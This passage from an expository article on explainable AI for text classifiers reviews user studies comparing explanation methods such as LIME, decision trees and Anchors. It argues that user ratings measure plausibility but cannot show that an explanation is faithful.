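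| Method | Choosing a classifier | Guessing the answer | Resolving doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM adapted to text | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05, −0.13 | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.10, −0.11 |

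LIME made the classifier's answer easiest to guess. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that highlighted typical words for the predicted category would also do well. Choosing between classifiers is closer to what a developer needs to do. On the reviews, no method helped people do this significantly better than random words did.

The explanations may still have been faithful, because the poor review classifier had only stopped training too early and may have relied on much the same words as the good one. The flaw in the newsgroup classifier described earlier, which relied on header words such as "Posting", was easier to spot.

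Presentation also affected people's choices. When two explanations were about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more pieces of evidence, and they sometimes marked down phrases that began or ended in odd places. The decision trees often gave less evidence for the better classifier, which may explain their negative scores.

When the classifier was wrong with low confidence, people were usually wrong too, and every explanation method had a negative average score on those texts. In one exception, the classifier gave a computer science abstract a score of 0.48 for physics and only 0.07 for computer science. The evidence shown for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning. This unconvincing evidence helped the participant, who confidently chose computer science.

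### What users find satisfying

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, measured both fidelity and users' opinions. They explained a linear support vector classifier of IMDb reviews by fitting other models to imitate it. With 1,000 words as features, a logistic regression matched the classifier's decisions 99% of the time, a decision tree 78%, and a method that learns very short rules 62%.

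The study concludes that explanations based on word weights have higher fidelity than those based on rules. But the classifier was itself a weighted sum of words, which a logistic regression can copy almost perfectly. The decision tree might have had higher fidelity if the classifier had followed rules.

In the user study, 42 people classified reviews with and without explanations. They then rated four explanations of one decision from 1 to 5 and, for another decision, chose the explanation they trusted most.

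| Method | What it describes | Satisfaction | Votes for most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | all reviews, by word weights | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | all reviews, by rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | a group of reviews, by a rule | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | one review, by word weights | 2.55 | 2 |

Global explanations were more satisfying and more trusted, but less practical. Cesarini and colleagues call Anchors the most useful method because its rules sped up people's answers the most. They don't report whether the answers were more often correct, and a rule that tells people which category to choose could save time even when it is wrong.

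The reasons people gave for their trust were about plausibility. One said the words were "really related to the movie", and another that the explanation "sounds like a review". Words that matter across thousands of reviews usually look sensible, whether or not they determined how a particular review was classified. LIME, which is designed to explain individual decisions, got only two of the 39 valid votes, even though its scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the effects of changing the words.

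### What ratings can establish

Recent user studies mostly examine language models' answers rather than conventional text classifiers, but they also find gaps between what people say and what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust (an attitude) from reliance (a choice to act on the AI's advice). It cites earlier evidence that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions people and AI make together.

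Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the system's explanations tended to report more reliance, while those who checked the underlying evidence tended to report less. Some participants read the explanations critically and took faulty logic as a sign that the decision was unreliable. Checking the logic can expose a bad argument, but it can't identify a sound argument that played no part in the model's decision.

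Other studies suggest that factors unrelated to accuracy affect people's ratings. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied the amount of persuasive material in explanations of a biased model. As the title indicates, this material led people to support the model without justification. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people's trust in generated answers did not always match the answers' quality, and some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they knew the topic.

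Ratings are still worth collecting, because a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can read it. They can show that a chart is superfluous or that highlights reduce effort. But ratings measure plausibility, so they can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

To learn whether faithfulness changes what people do, researchers would have to vary it separately from plausibility. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does something similar with language models' written reasoning, varying both its correctness and its tone. For text classifiers, researchers could train two that give the same label for different reasons, like the two kettle classifiers, and show participants the explanation "refund, broken" for both. Average ratings should then be the same, since everyone sees the same screen. But participants' accuracy would differ when they predicted the label for "lovely new kettle".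 Most would presumably say "not a complaint", which is right for the original classifier and wrong for the one that responds only to "kettle".
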